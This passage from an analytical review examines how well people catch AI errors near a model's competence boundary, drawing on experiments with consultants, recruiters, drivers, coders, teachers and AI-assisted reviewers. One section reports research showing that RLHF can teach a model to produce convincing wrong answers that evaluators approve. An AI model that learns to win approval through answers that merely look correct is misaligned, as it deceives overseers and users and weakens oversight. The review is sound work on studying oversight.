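The researchers struggled to find a task that a good consultant could do and GPT-4 could not, because GPT-4 was more capable than they had expected. In One Useful Thing's *centaurs and cyborgs*, Ethan Mollick, one of the researchers, explains that they used the AI's blind spots to make sure it gave "a wrong, but convincing, answer". They chose a brand strategy case in which the consultants had to combine figures from a spreadsheet with subtle clues in interview notes. GPT-4 handled the figures correctly but missed a crucial point in the interviews.

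Digital Data Design Institute's *What a Landmark AI Study Tells Us About When to Trust* (2026), a summary from the Harvard institute to which several of the researchers belong, gives the results:

| Group | Correct on the brand strategy case | Assistance loss |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% | – |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% | 13.9 points |
| GPT-4 and prompting overview | 60% | 24.5 points |

The participants were professionals doing work much like their own, with an incentive to do it well, and the control group shows that most of them could have solved the case alone. That is why the summary attributes the loss to overreliance. The overview made things worse, or at least did not help, apparently because learning to get more out of a model does not teach people when to disbelieve it.

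If GPT-4 gave the wrong recommendation to everyone who had access to it, at most 29.4% of one group and 40% of the other accepted it, since those are the shares who ended up with a wrong answer. Some of them would have been wrong anyway, as 15.5% of the control group were. On that assumption, the consultants caught most of the errors, even though the researchers had picked the case because the AI's answer would be convincing. But some consultants may have used GPT-4 only for parts of the case, or got a better answer from it, and the miss rate among those who did see a wrong recommendation would then be higher.

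Graders also assessed how well the consultants had written up their recommendations. Consultants who used AI scored higher on this even when their answer was wrong. Anyone reading the finished memos, such as a manager, would therefore see more wrong answers than without AI, and those answers would be better written.

### Why assistance loss can peak when nothing else does

Another assignment, thinking up a new product and planning how to bring it to market, lay inside the frontier. Consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more subtasks, worked about 25% faster and produced work that graders rated about 32% higher. The AI helped weaker consultants more. Those who scored in the lower half on a test beforehand improved by 31%, compared with 11% for those in the upper half.

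The two assignments don't establish that oversight gets worse as tasks get harder, because they differ in kind as well as in difficulty, and the researchers scored one by quality ratings and the other by whether the answer was right. The experiment shows that people can lose accuracy at one point just outside the frontier, but not that they lose the most there, because neither assignment lies far beyond it.

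There is still a good reason to expect that they do. If a share r of people take the AI's answer and the rest work as they would have done alone, then

assistance loss = r × (people's accuracy alone − the AI's accuracy).

Suppose r is always 25%. On an easy task, where people alone are right 95% of the time and the AI 98%, the loss is about −1 point, meaning the AI helps slightly. On a task where people are right 85% of the time and the AI 30%, the loss is about 14 points. On a very hard task, where people are right 20% of the time and the AI 5%, it is about 4 points. People are equally gullible at all three levels, but the loss is largest on the middle task because the AI has begun to fail there while people are still usually right.

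Dell'Acqua and colleagues looked for such a task, so their figures are closer to the worst case than to a typical one. The figures don't measure how often such tasks come up in ordinary work. But the researchers had trouble finding one, which suggests that, for GPT-4 and experienced consultants, such tasks were uncommon, or at least not easy to recognise.

*Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) simulates users deciding whether to follow an AI's advice, and shows how much different measures can diverge. Overreliance rises steadily with difficulty, from about 0.02 to 0.38, with no peak in the middle. On the hardest tasks, a better AI reduces it to 0.16. Regret, the paper's term for the loss from users' mistakes about when to rely on the AI, is highest (0.441) on hard tasks with a good AI, although overreliance is fairly low there (0.119). Regret is high because users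 defer too much and rarely rely on themselves when they should. With a poor AI on hard tasks, overreliance is much higher (0.280) but regret is only 0.167, since the users would have done badly alone too. These results follow from the modellers' assumptions, so they are not evidence about real people.

### Carrying trust from one task to another

The miss rate itself can peak just past the boundary only if people extend trust from tasks the AI does well to slightly harder ones. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) measured how people do this in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* They define the *human generalization function* as the probability a person assigns to a model answering one question correctly, given how it answered another.

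Vafa and colleagues asked people to estimate how likely a language model was to get a question right. People then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The survey collected 18,972 such judgements, on questions from 79 tasks that ranged from law and literature to logic puzzles. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate, so the researchers concentrated on pairs that seemed likely to produce a change. They then trained BERT, a small language model, to predict when people would revise, which it did fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.81.

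BERT predicted that people would be more likely to change their minds about what a model could do after a wrong answer (a 46% chance on average) than after a right one (32%). Difficulty also mattered: people were unlikely to change their minds about whether a model could answer a complex chemistry question after it correctly answered a basic question about colour, but were more likely to if it got the colour question wrong.

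This fits poorly with the simplest account of the worry, in which success on easier tasks makes people trust the AI on harder ones. People seem, sensibly, to treat success on an easy question as weak evidence about a hard one. Vafa and colleagues warn that their interpretation of individual examples does not always hold. Each judgement in the survey also concerned the effect of a single answer, and someone who has watched a model succeed several hundred times may well generalise more freely.

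Dreyfuss and Raux, in *Human Learning about AI*, found a matching pattern with 414 school mathematics problems. Participants predicted whether ChatGPT would solve a problem, saw how it did on another one, and predicted again. A success raised their expectations more when the problem was hard for people, and a failure lowered them more when the problem was easy for people. Before seeing any results, they already expected ChatGPT to do worse on harder problems. Their estimate of its chances fell by about 3 points for every 10-point rise in a problem's human failure rate, compared with about 6.5 points when they predicted how another person would do.

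So people do expect AI to make more errors on harder tasks, though they expect a smaller increase than they would from a person. The judges in Zhou's study probably expected more errors too, but still did not reject more answers. This suggests that the main problem is people not acting on the expectation, at least when rejecting an answer requires some idea of what is wrong with it.

The expectation was also mistaken in Dreyfuss and Raux's experiment. The version of ChatGPT they used got 82% of the problems right, against 67% for the average person, and its accuracy had no correlation with how hard people found each problem. Zhou and colleagues used questions with a far wider range of difficulty and found a strong correlation in nearly all cases. These results are compatible, because what is hard for people tends to be hard for models over a wide range of difficulty, but the two can be uncorrelated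 within a narrow one. The region just past what a model can reliably do is narrow, so human difficulty may be least useful there for predicting whether the model will be right.

If people trust an AI because it succeeds at hard tasks, they are most likely to trust it too much on tasks that look *easier* than the ones they have seen it do. Vafa and colleagues give examples from Llama-2 (70B), one of Meta's models. People who saw it correctly work out an economic quantity became more confident that it could evaluate a line of basic arithmetic, which it got wrong. It also kept track of which players had swapped positions in a football match, but failed on an almost identical problem.

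Dreyfuss and Raux tested how such reasoning affects decisions. Participants chose 60 times whether to give a problem to a person or an AI, and saw the result after each choice. On the easy set, people were right 78% of the time and the AI 66%. On the hard set, people were right 23% of the time and the AI again 66%. The best policy was to use the AI only for the hard set. When the AI had a name and a human manner, 34% of participants ended up using it for both sets, which lowered their accuracy on the easy problems by 12 points. When the experimenters described the same AI as a neutral "black box", only 15% did. These percentages are rough because each group had fewer than 60 people. But few people who review AI output get immediate feedback on every choice, as these participants did.

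*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) points the same way. Its participants tended to overestimate AI agents' performance relative to their own, and expected an agent that was good at one thing to be good at others, even after seeing evidence to the contrary. Such people base their trust on a general impression of the system rather than on its record on neighbouring tasks. They would be slow to notice the boundary of what it can reliably do, whether they came to it from easier tasks or harder ones.

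### Whether better models mislead people more

Vafa and colleagues argue that this kind of generalising can make a more capable model worse in use. For example, one model might do only arithmetic, while another can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. Someone who sees the second model do multivariable calculus will probably trust it with all of mathematics, including the single-variable calculus it gets wrong, whereas the first model's user will stick to arithmetic and get right answers.

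To see whether real models have this problem, the researchers compared people's expectations, as estimated by BERT, with what eight models could do. If a person gives a model probability b of answering a question correctly, the score is b when the model is right and α × (1 − b) when it is wrong. The researchers rescaled the average score so that 1 is perfect. The weight α represents the stakes. It describes a user who relies on the model only if b is at least α/(1 + α), which is 50% when α = 1 and 99% when α = 99.

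GPT-4 scored best of the eight models at the 50% threshold, with 0.569, and worst at the 99% threshold, with 0.379. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences.

The direction of that reversal is more striking than its size, which is little more than one percentage point. When α is 99, nearly all the weight falls on questions that the model gets wrong, so the score is close to the average of 1 − b on those questions. GPT-4's score of 0.379 therefore means that people would have given it slightly more than a 60% chance of being right on questions it got wrong. The best score at that threshold, 0.392 for the much weaker Alpaca, also implies a figure of just over 60%. The more notable result is that people's expectations are poor at identifying the errors of any of these models when they have only one earlier answer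 to go on.

### Whether errors on easy tasks put people off

Seeing a model fail at an easy task might make people more wary of it. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested this with 577 American adults and a tool that draws diagrams from written instructions. Each participant first watched the tool attempt ten diagrams, from simple chains of three boxes to more complex ones with seven boxes and a fork. The experimenters made the tool fail on one, three or five of the ten, either the simplest diagrams or the most complex.

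The participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of $0.50 for each success. Those who bid at least as much as a randomly drawn price paid that price and got to use the tool, and the others did not. Under this procedure, it makes sense to bid what the chance is worth to you.

Raising the error rate lowered the average bid from $0.27 to $0.24 to $0.21. People who had seen the tool fail on easy diagrams bid $0.23 on average and those who had seen it fail on hard ones bid $0.25, a difference that could be chance (p = 0.16). Anthis and colleagues had expected errors on easy tasks to lower bids more.

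That seems to contradict Dreyfuss and Raux, but the null result is weaker evidence than it looks. The standard error of the difference was about a cent, so the data are compatible with an effect of up to about 3 cents, which is as much as two additional errors lowered bids for the tool. The comparison also averages over new diagrams of all difficulty levels. Someone who had learned that the tool fails on simple diagrams might bid less on those and more on complex ones, and the average would not show it. Errors on easy diagrams lowered people's general expectations of AI more than errors on hard ones did. In the group that saw five errors, errors on easy diagrams also lowered the bids of people who rarely read or watch anything about AI.

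Anthis and colleagues suggest that it matters whether the AI's pattern of errors matches what people expected, which they call *alignment*, and how clearly people can see the pattern, which they call *clarity*. A calculator's pattern is clear, for example, because everybody knows what it can and can't do, even though it is nothing like a person. In this experiment the pattern was easy to see, since the participants watched the diagrams in order of difficulty and then got a summary. Real users have to work out an uneven pattern from scattered examples, so the result may not extend to them.

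The bids also give a rough measure of how strongly people react to the error rate. When success pays $0.50, a tool that succeeds 90% of the time is worth $0.45 per attempt, one that succeeds 70% of the time is worth $0.35, and one that succeeds half the time is worth $0.25. The value drops by 20 cents across that range, but the actual bids dropped by only 6 cents. Part of the gap may come from participants' doubts about their own ability to write the instructions. If those doubts took 40% off the value in every case, the bids should have been $0.27, $0.21 and $0.15, still a drop of 12 cents. People adjusted in the right direction, but not by enough. A reviewer who did the same would become more suspicious past the boundary, but too slowly to keep up with the errors.

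How an error looks may matter more than how hard the task was. Dreyfuss and Raux also ran a field experiment with a parenting chatbot, in which about 900 current or expecting parents saw real answers that were equally useless, though some were stranger than others. If a parent asks which car seat to buy, for example, advice on where to install the seat is a more reasonable mistake than advice on baby food. The strange answers reduced people's estimates of the chatbot's performance by 80% more than the reasonable ones did, and 39% of those who saw them chose to receive a link to the chatbot afterwards, compared with 49% of the others. So if a model mostly makes reasonable mistakes near the limit of what it can reliably do, people could see quite a few of them, and even recognise them as errors, without losing much trust.

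Both experiments measure willingness to use an AI, not the ability to catch its mistakes. People also don't always use AI as they intend to. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) compared people's predicted use of AI with their actual use on 12 tasks, each with an easy and a difficult version. Actual use differed significantly from predicted use on eight of the easy versions but only three of the difficult ones. On those eight, people typically used AI more than they had predicted. More than half of the participants asked AI for another word for "enjoy", though almost none had expected to. Over a fifth asked it what day comes two days after Monday. People who use AI this way see many correct answers to questions they could have answered themselves, and get hardly any practice in checking.

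## Experiments that change how reliable or convincing the AI is

Tasks that are harder for the AI are usually harder for the reviewer too, so an experiment that varies difficulty cannot easily show whether people missed an error because they trusted the AI or because they could not judge the answer. Researchers can separate the two by keeping the task the same and changing how often the AI is right, how well it has done so far, how noticeable its mistakes are, or who or what people think produced the answer. Such experiments compare a better AI with a worse one, so they test the driving researchers' valley more directly than the claim about the competence boundary. But they also show how the miss rate, m, responds to the error rate, e, and every version of the claim depends on that relationship.

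### Recruiters with a better and a worse AI

For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua, who also led the experiment with consultants, hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 applications each for a software engineering job. They had to decide whether each candidate's mathematical ability was above a threshold. The applications came from an international survey that had tested everyone's mathematics, so Dell'Acqua knew the right answers. The recruiters earned their usual hourly rate, about $40 on average, plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

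Dell'Acqua randomly gave each recruiter one of three AI tools, or none. The tools were right 100%, about 85% and about 75% of the time. The instructions stated the tool's accuracy, and recruiters could try it on eight practice applications with feedback. The results below are for the 162 recruiters who passed an attention check, on the next 32 applications, which they judged without feedback. The figures for the groups with AI are regression estimates.

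| AI tool | Followed the AI | Right decisions | Time per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72.3% | 20 seconds |
| Right 75% of the time | 53% | 75.4% | 30 seconds |
| Right 85% of the time | 74% | 74.4% | 19 seconds |
| Always right | 85% | 84.8% | 19 seconds |

Recruiters with the 75% tool spent about 50% longer on each application than those without AI. They also spent longer than recruiters with the 85% tool, a difference far too large to be chance. But they made the right decision only one percentage point more often than the 85% group, which could easily be chance (p = 0.52). Dell'Acqua found a clearer difference on a ten-point scale that also counts how confident the recruiter was. Recruiters with the 75% tool scored about 0.2 points higher on it (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the controls).

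The two groups' accuracy was nearly the same, but they seem to have made different kinds of mistakes. There are only two possible decisions about a candidate, so a recruiter who rejects a wrong recommendation is always right. The right recommendations that people follow count towards both "followed" and "right", and cancel out when one share is subtracted from the other. That leaves

m = (share followed − share right + e) / 2e.

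This gives a miss rate (the share of the tool's errors that recruiters accepted) of about 48% for the 85% tool and about 5% for the 75% tool. The undetected-error rate, u, was therefore about 7% of all decisions with the better tool and about 1% with the worse one. However, recruiters with the worse tool also rejected 31% of its correct recommendations, compared with 22% for those with the better tool, so about a quarter of the decisions were wrong in both groups.

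It is hard to believe that people who misjudge more than a quarter of candidates unaided would have a miss rate of only 5%. The calculation also combines separate regression estimates with rounded figures for the tools' accuracy, so only the direction of the result deserves much weight. That direction matches the informed reviewer in the earlier worked example, who becomes stricter as errors become more common. Zhou's judges, who had to work out for themselves that errors had become common, did not become stricter.

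Experience did not clearly help recruiters use the AI well. The perfect tool raised inexperienced recruiters' accuracy by about 17 points but experienced recruiters' accuracy by only 11, apparently because the experienced recruiters overruled it more often. Experienced recruiters did slightly better with the 75% tool than with the 85% tool, but that difference is well within the margin of error.

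### How people usually tell the recruiter study

Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence* describes the recruiters with high-quality AI as lazy and careless, and reports that they made worse decisions than recruiters with low-quality AI "or no AI at all". In *Human-AI collaboration*, Collins (2024) checked the working paper and found that raw accuracy was about the same in all three groups. If anything, recruiters did slightly better with the 85% tool than with none, so the experiment did not find that AI assistance made them less accurate.

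Collins thinks the more important comparison is with the AI on its own. If the recruiters had always followed the better tool's recommendations, they would have been right 85% of the time. Overruling it lowered their accuracy to 74%. With the worse tool, their good and bad interventions cancelled out. Collins concludes that employers should take people out of simple prediction tasks like this one instead of trying to keep them attentive.

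It is also unclear what made the recruiters with the 75% tool work harder. The instructions described the better tool as performing "very well" with "a few mistakes", and the worse one as performing "well" with "some mistakes". Collins doubts that people react much to the difference between 85% and 75%, so any effect may have come from the wording. The practice round would not have helped much either, because in eight applications the better tool makes about one mistake on average and the worse one makes two, a difference too small to notice reliably.

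Collins expects the difference in accuracy to disappear if somebody repeats the experiment, but thinks the difference in time and effort is more likely to remain. If the differences came from how the AI was described, an employer might keep people alert by describing a good AI more modestly. The experiment would then have measured how people respond to an AI's reputation, which is still relevant to the valley because people usually hear how good a model is before they have much experience of its errors.

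### After half an hour of reliable driving

People who are warned about an AI's limits do not always act on the warning. Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, had people supervise a highly reliable automated car on a test track. A safety driver in the back seat was really driving the car. After 30 minutes, the car in front changed lanes and revealed a stationary object about three seconds ahead, either a garbage bag or a balloon shaped like a car. The automated car did not brake or give a warning. Of the 76 people who faced this situation, 21 crashed while looking straight at the object.

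*Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) gives more detail on the same 76 drivers. The experimenters had told all of them to supervise the car and warned them that it might not handle objects in the lane. Sixty had received classroom training on this. During the drive, reminders appeared whenever a driver looked away from the road too long or too often. Some drivers also had to keep their hands on the wheel, but they responded no earlier than the others.

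Only drivers who reported high trust in the automation crashed. They were watching the road, as they had been reminded to, but 95% of them said afterwards that they had expected the car to deal with the object. Most either did not realise that they needed to act or realised it too late.

This is close to a physical version of a task just beyond what an AI can reliably do. The car had driven without trouble for half an hour and then met an object it was not designed to handle. More than a quarter of the drivers failed to act, even though they knew about the limit in general terms, much as Zhou's judges knew which questions were hard. But 55 of the 76 drivers avoided the object, so the result does not support the stronger claim that people miss most failures of this kind.

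The experiment also can't show that the reliable half-hour caused the crashes, because every driver had one. Testing that would require a second group whose car had already made a mistake or two. The drivers rated their trust only after the event, when those who had crashed had an obvious reason to say they had trusted the car. They also had only three seconds, and a reviewer who can stop and think might recover from the same false expectation.

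Lu and colleagues describe the lumberjack hypothesis, which Onnasch and colleagues (2014) tested in their meta-analysis, as being about the *degree* of automation. Degree means how much of the job the machine does, not how reliably it does it. A system that only points out a problem may fail just as often as one that also fixes it.

The meta-analysis therefore does not show that people handle failures worse when failures are rarer. It is more relevant to the change from AI that suggests lines of code to AI that writes, runs and revises a whole program, because that change increases the degree of automation whether or not the error rate changes.

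### Code that passes the checks

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied this more autonomous kind of AI, a coding agent that edits the program directly. Each of 36 people with at least basic Python used the agent for six short programming tasks. In two of the tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two, it had a silent defect, which the automatic checks did not catch. In the other two, the code failed the checks and a comment pointed out the problem.

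Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own inputs and ask the agent questions. They had to pass the checks before moving on, but the researchers had told them that the checks covered only basic functionality and did not guarantee that the code met every requirement.

People readily recognised that the code was faulty when the checks failed, but they fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results. In one task, the program had to keep a running total of a member's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily expose the defect, but testing a charge with an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

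Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far people got with each defect:

| Stage | Cases | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Silent defects | 71 | – |
| Assessed a risk specific to the task | 40 | 56% |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 | 88% |
| Recognised the defect | 30 | 86% |
| Fixed it | 26 | 87% |

Participants fixed the other two defects without going through these stages.

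In 65 of the 71 cases, people went beyond the compulsory checks, but in 23 of those the extra work was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. Once people looked into something specific to the task, each later step succeeded nearly nine times in ten. The main difficulty was thinking of what might be wrong. In five cases, people also had evidence of the defect on the screen but did not see what it meant.

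By this count, people failed to recognise about 55% of the silent defects, and 61% remained in the finished code. That miss rate is above one half, as we would expect if the worry about oversight is correct, but the researchers had designed these defects to get past the checks. Results also varied widely between tasks, with people fixing 75% of the defects in the billing task but only 8% in another.

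The participants had little way of knowing how often the agent failed. Half of the programs that passed the checks at the first attempt were defective, a much higher rate than most people would expect from a tool they had been given to use. At that rate, the informed reviewer in the worked example misses 23% of errors. The participants missed more than twice that share, either because they expected fewer errors or because the errors were harder to spot than the example assumes.

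After three tasks, the researchers showed participants how their programs had performed. The share of silent defects participants fixed rose from 28% in those tasks to 51% in the next three. They were no more likely than before to do any extra checking, but they recognised the defects much more often. Some of the improvement may be due to practice. One participant, who had been sure of all three programs and then learned that one had failed, suspected a trap and checked more thoroughly from then on.

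Participants' confidence barely indicated whether they had missed the defect. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where they left the defect in, and their average confidence was only slightly higher when they fixed it. The time they spent was a better indicator, at 10.8 minutes on tasks where they recognised the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it, although part of the difference must be the time it takes to repair the code. Beginners in Python fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

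People fixed a silent defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came immediately after a visible failure, but in only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues took this as a sign that a visible failure makes people more careful for a short time. They call the evidence suggestive because the 1-in-11 figure comes from just six people.

A fading effect does not fully explain the numbers either. People who met the silent defect before the visible failure caught it 39% of the time. If the failure only made people careful for a while, the catch rate after the correct task should have returned to about 39%, but it fell to 9%. The low figure may be chance. If it is real, a single success after the failure lowered people's vigilance by more than the failure had raised it. That would support the assumption, which the literal version of the claim depends on, that trust earned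 on one task carries over to the next.

### When reviewers form their own view first

The programmers saw the agent's answer before forming their own. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) reversed the order. Twelve people with teaching experience watched 12 teaching videos and scored each from 1 to 5 on ten aspects, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw an AI judge's scores and reasons, rated how far they agreed with each, and could change their own scores. The researchers had changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points to make them wrong. The participants knew that the AI could be wrong, but not that anyone had planted errors.

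The experts caught an average of 44% of the 26 planted errors that the researchers considered valid, meaning that they rated their agreement at 1 or 2 out of 5. They also objected to 10% of the AI's correct scores. In the signal-detection model, these rates give a d′ of about 1.1, somewhat below the 1.5 in the worked example. Larger errors were easier to catch. The experts objected to 29% of two-point errors and 41% of three-point errors, but still only 55% of four-point errors, where the planted score was at the opposite end of the scale from the AI's own.

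The damage was limited because the experts already had their own scores. They changed their scores in 21% of cases when the AI's score was a planted error, so these errors can have affected at most about a fifth of the final scores. An expert who doesn't object to a wrong score but keeps their own has missed the error without relying on it. This supports Siddique's advice that engineers should list hazards themselves before they consult the AI. The drawback is that the experts changed their scores about as rarely when the AI was right, in 17% of cases.

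Planted errors are also an easier test than a model's own errors. Dong and colleagues excluded planted errors that experts could not have verified from the video itself, and deliberately made the rest large. A model's own one-point error on an aspect that requires outside knowledge would presumably be harder to catch.

### The same mistake under two labels

People may defer to AI advice partly for reasons that have nothing to do with AI. Few experiments can test this, because most have no group that receives the same wrong advice from a person. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) included one. The researchers showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's five answers to an exercise, along with a suggested grade of 5 out of 10. The teachers could see which answers were right. The student had either four right answers, which deserved an 8, or one, which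 deserved a 2, so the suggested grade was always three points off. The researchers randomly attributed that grade to a colleague or an AI system, then asked the teachers for their own.

When the suggested grade was too low, the teachers' grades were on average 1.39 points from the fair one if the suggestion was labelled as a colleague's, and 1.59 points if it was labelled as AI's. In the researchers' regression, the difference was 0.30 points, an increase of 22%. When the suggested grade was too high, the label made no significant difference.

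Anyone could see that the grade was wrong by counting the right answers, so keeping the 5 reflected overreliance rather than a lack of expertise. The 5 was three points off, and the teachers as a group removed only about half of that error, even when they believed a colleague had given the grade. The AI label made this problem worse, but only when the AI was too strict.

Goulas and colleagues attribute more than half of the effect to how teachers saw the AI's ability and responsibility. That explanation does not fit entirely with the teachers' ratings, which were on average less favourable to the AI than to the human colleague, whether the grade was too low or too high. Deference was strongest among younger, highly educated teachers who were confident with technology, the people a school would be most likely to put in charge of such a system.

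Whether reviewers catch an error can depend on its direction as well as its size. They may accept a harsh verdict from a machine because it looks rigorous, but check a generous one more carefully. If a model's errors near its competence boundary mostly look rigorous, reviewers will miss more of them than its overall error rate would suggest. The teachers' experiment cannot show whether models mostly make such errors there, because the researchers wrote the errors themselves.

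### Training that makes errors more convincing

In all the experiments above, the researchers chose what the errors looked like, but training can also change how errors look. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a model is trained to produce answers that people rate highly. Raters sometimes approve of wrong answers, so the model can learn to get high ratings without being correct.

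*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) compares a model before and after RLHF on questions about a text and on programming problems, whose answers a computer can score. The researchers recruited people through universities and the freelance platform Upwork to judge the outputs. They measured how often the model was right, how often people approved, how often people's verdicts were wrong, and what share of the wrong answers people accepted (the miss rate, m).

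The training raised m, with people accepting more wrong answers from the trained model than from the original. The errors themselves had become harder to recognise. The increase cannot have arisen because the trained model failed on a different, trickier set of questions, since the researchers calculated m only on questions that both versions got wrong.

In the signal-detection model, this kind of fall in d′ could make the miss rate peak just past the boundary. The experiment does not show that the fall happens there, because it compares two versions of a model rather than easy and hard tasks. But there is reason to expect it there, because a model can usually win approval easily with a right answer on tasks it can do, and only with an answer that looks right on tasks it cannot. The pressure towards convincing errors should therefore begin at about the point where the model stops being reliable.

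However, a model can also give convincing answers to questions far beyond its ability, which reviewers are less able to judge, so the effect may not weaken there. In that case d′ would keep falling and there would be no peak. The experiment shows that training on approval can have this effect, but it used a model from 2024, so it doesn't show how large the effect is in current models.

### What review adds on each side of the boundary

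The recruiters made a good AI's results worse by overruling it. Whether this is typical depends on whether the person or the AI is better at the task. Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) pooled 106 experiments on people working with AI and found that the combination did better when the person alone outperformed the AI alone.

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) found that giving radiologists an AI's predictions did not improve their performance on average, although giving them more information about the patient's context did. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of what they had seen for themselves, even though the two overlapped. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, it is best to give each case either to a person or to the AI,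 and only rarely to a person with AI help.

A simple calculation shows why the stronger party matters. For a yes-or-no decision, let f be the share of the AI's right answers that the reviewer wrongly rejects. Review then improves on the AI alone only if the errors it corrects outnumber the ones it introduces:

e × (1 − m) > (1 − e) × f.

A reviewer who does as well as the experts in Dong's study, catching 44% of errors and rejecting 10% of right answers, helps only if the AI is wrong more than about 19% of the time.

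| Outputs that are wrong (e) | Errors corrected, per 100 outputs | Errors introduced, per 100 outputs | Errors that get through, per 100 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.9 | 9.8 | 1.1 |
| 15% | 6.6 | 8.5 | 8.4 |
| 30% | 13.2 | 7.0 | 16.8 |
| 50% | 22.0 | 5.0 | 28.0 |

A real reviewer would probably object less often to an AI that is nearly always right, as people do when targets are rare, and would therefore do less harm in the first row. But the pattern does not depend on the exact figures. Well inside the boundary, the AI makes few errors for the reviewer to catch and gives many right answers that the reviewer might wrongly change, so review can easily make the results worse. Past the boundary, the same reviewer does more good than harm.

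This conflicts with one meaning of "weakest". Oversight is weakest where the model is most reliable if the word refers to what review adds to the AI, but if it refers to the errors that get through, this reviewer is worse past the boundary and worse still further out. An organisation could conclude from the first two columns of figures that its reviewers had become useful, even though its users were receiving more undetected errors than ever, as the last column shows.

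The consultants seem to contradict Vaccaro's result, because they were stronger than GPT-4 on the brand strategy case and yet did worse with its help than without it. But this was a single task, chosen because the AI would fail at it, so its recommendation could not improve their answers. In most experiments people work through many cases, and an AI that is weaker overall can still be right about some that the person would get wrong. Across a whole range of strategy cases, the consultants might have done better with GPT-4 than without it, even if they lost as heavily on this one. To benefit, though, they would have to reject its advice more often when it was wrong than when it was right, and the cases it gets wrong need not look any different from the others.

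## Experiments in which AI helps people check AI

People can use AI to help them reject an AI's wrong advice. For example, a model can list alternative answers, find evidence, criticise a draft or argue the other side. Most proposals for scalable oversight depend on this kind of help. But the helper may fail on the same items as the model under review if both lack the same knowledge. Reviewers would then get good help where they hardly need it, but poor help past the boundary of what the AI can reliably do, where they need it most.

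### Better where the model is right, worse where it is wrong

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, assembled 3,957 items from eight datasets, the largest known collection of tasks for testing this. Many items are oversight tasks, such as deciding whether an AI agent's report is deceptive or whether a household robot should refuse an instruction. Others are factual questions, reasoning puzzles or choices between two AI replies. The researchers collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people recruited online, three for each item in each of three conditions, and took the most common of the three answers as the group's verdict.

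In one condition, people answered without help. In another, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave them its three best answers, each with a short reason. To discourage people from deferring to the model, the researchers put the answers in random order and hid the model's confidence in them.

In the third condition, Gemini 3 Flash divided the task into smaller questions and answered each one several times. Its confidence was the share of those answers that agreed. Gemini filled in the answers it was confident about, which people could edit, and left the rest for them to answer. It then either divided the unresolved questions further or combined everything into a final answer for the person to review. This was meant to focus people's effort on the parts the model was unsure of.

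| Condition | All items | Items the model got right | Items the model got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help, compared with Sonnet | 62.5% | about 76% | 36.7% |
| Three candidates from Sonnet | 61.7% | about 84% | 20.6% |
| No help, compared with Gemini | 62.5% | about 78% | 36.2% |
| Subtasks from Gemini | 64.5% | about 89% | 21.8% |

Overall accuracy barely changed, but on items the model got wrong, people's accuracy fell by about 16 points with the candidates and 14 with the subtasks. Consultants using GPT-4 had a similar loss, 14 points, on a case chosen because GPT-4 would fail it. The losses here were measured on well over a thousand items, none of which were chosen for being misleading.

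Whether such help improves accuracy depends on how often the model is wrong. The candidates raised accuracy by 7.3 points where Sonnet was right and lowered it by 16.1 points where it was wrong. If those effects were the same at every error rate, the candidates would raise overall accuracy as long as the model was wrong on fewer than about 31% of items, and lower it beyond that. For the subtasks, the break-even point would be about 44%. Sonnet was wrong on 34.7% of items and Gemini on 36.6%, so the candidates slightly lowered overall accuracy and the subtasks slightly raised it. A manager who tested either kind of help on easy tasks would see a clear benefit and might then use it on tasks where it lowers accuracy.

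On the deception items, when Sonnet's first choice was wrong but another candidate answer was right, people who picked from the list of candidates chose the right one only 11% of the time. They did not know which candidate Sonnet preferred, so its written reasons probably persuaded them to choose a wrong one.

The subtasks left people little to do. On questions about cultural knowledge, Gemini filled in 96% of the subtasks and left none blank in 86.5% of sessions. Dividing a task by the model's confidence directs people to its errors only if the model is unsure when it is wrong. Dividing a task can also create new errors. One question asked for a Danish film director whose birth year was a given number of years from those of two other people. Gemini got the right name on its own, but the three participants never saw that answer. Each built on a different fact that Gemini had filled in and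 arrived at a different wrong director.

These comparisons are observational. Shi and colleagues ran the three conditions as separate studies, and we cannot tell from their records whether they assigned people at random, so the groups may have differed in ability or care. On the robot tasks, all the unassisted judgements came from only 11 people. They recognised 89.7% of unsafe plans, compared with 81.2% for people given candidates and 84.9% for people given subtasks. But a weaker group would normally do worse on every kind of item, whereas the assisted groups did better where the model was right and worse where it was wrong, as we would expect if people relied on the model.

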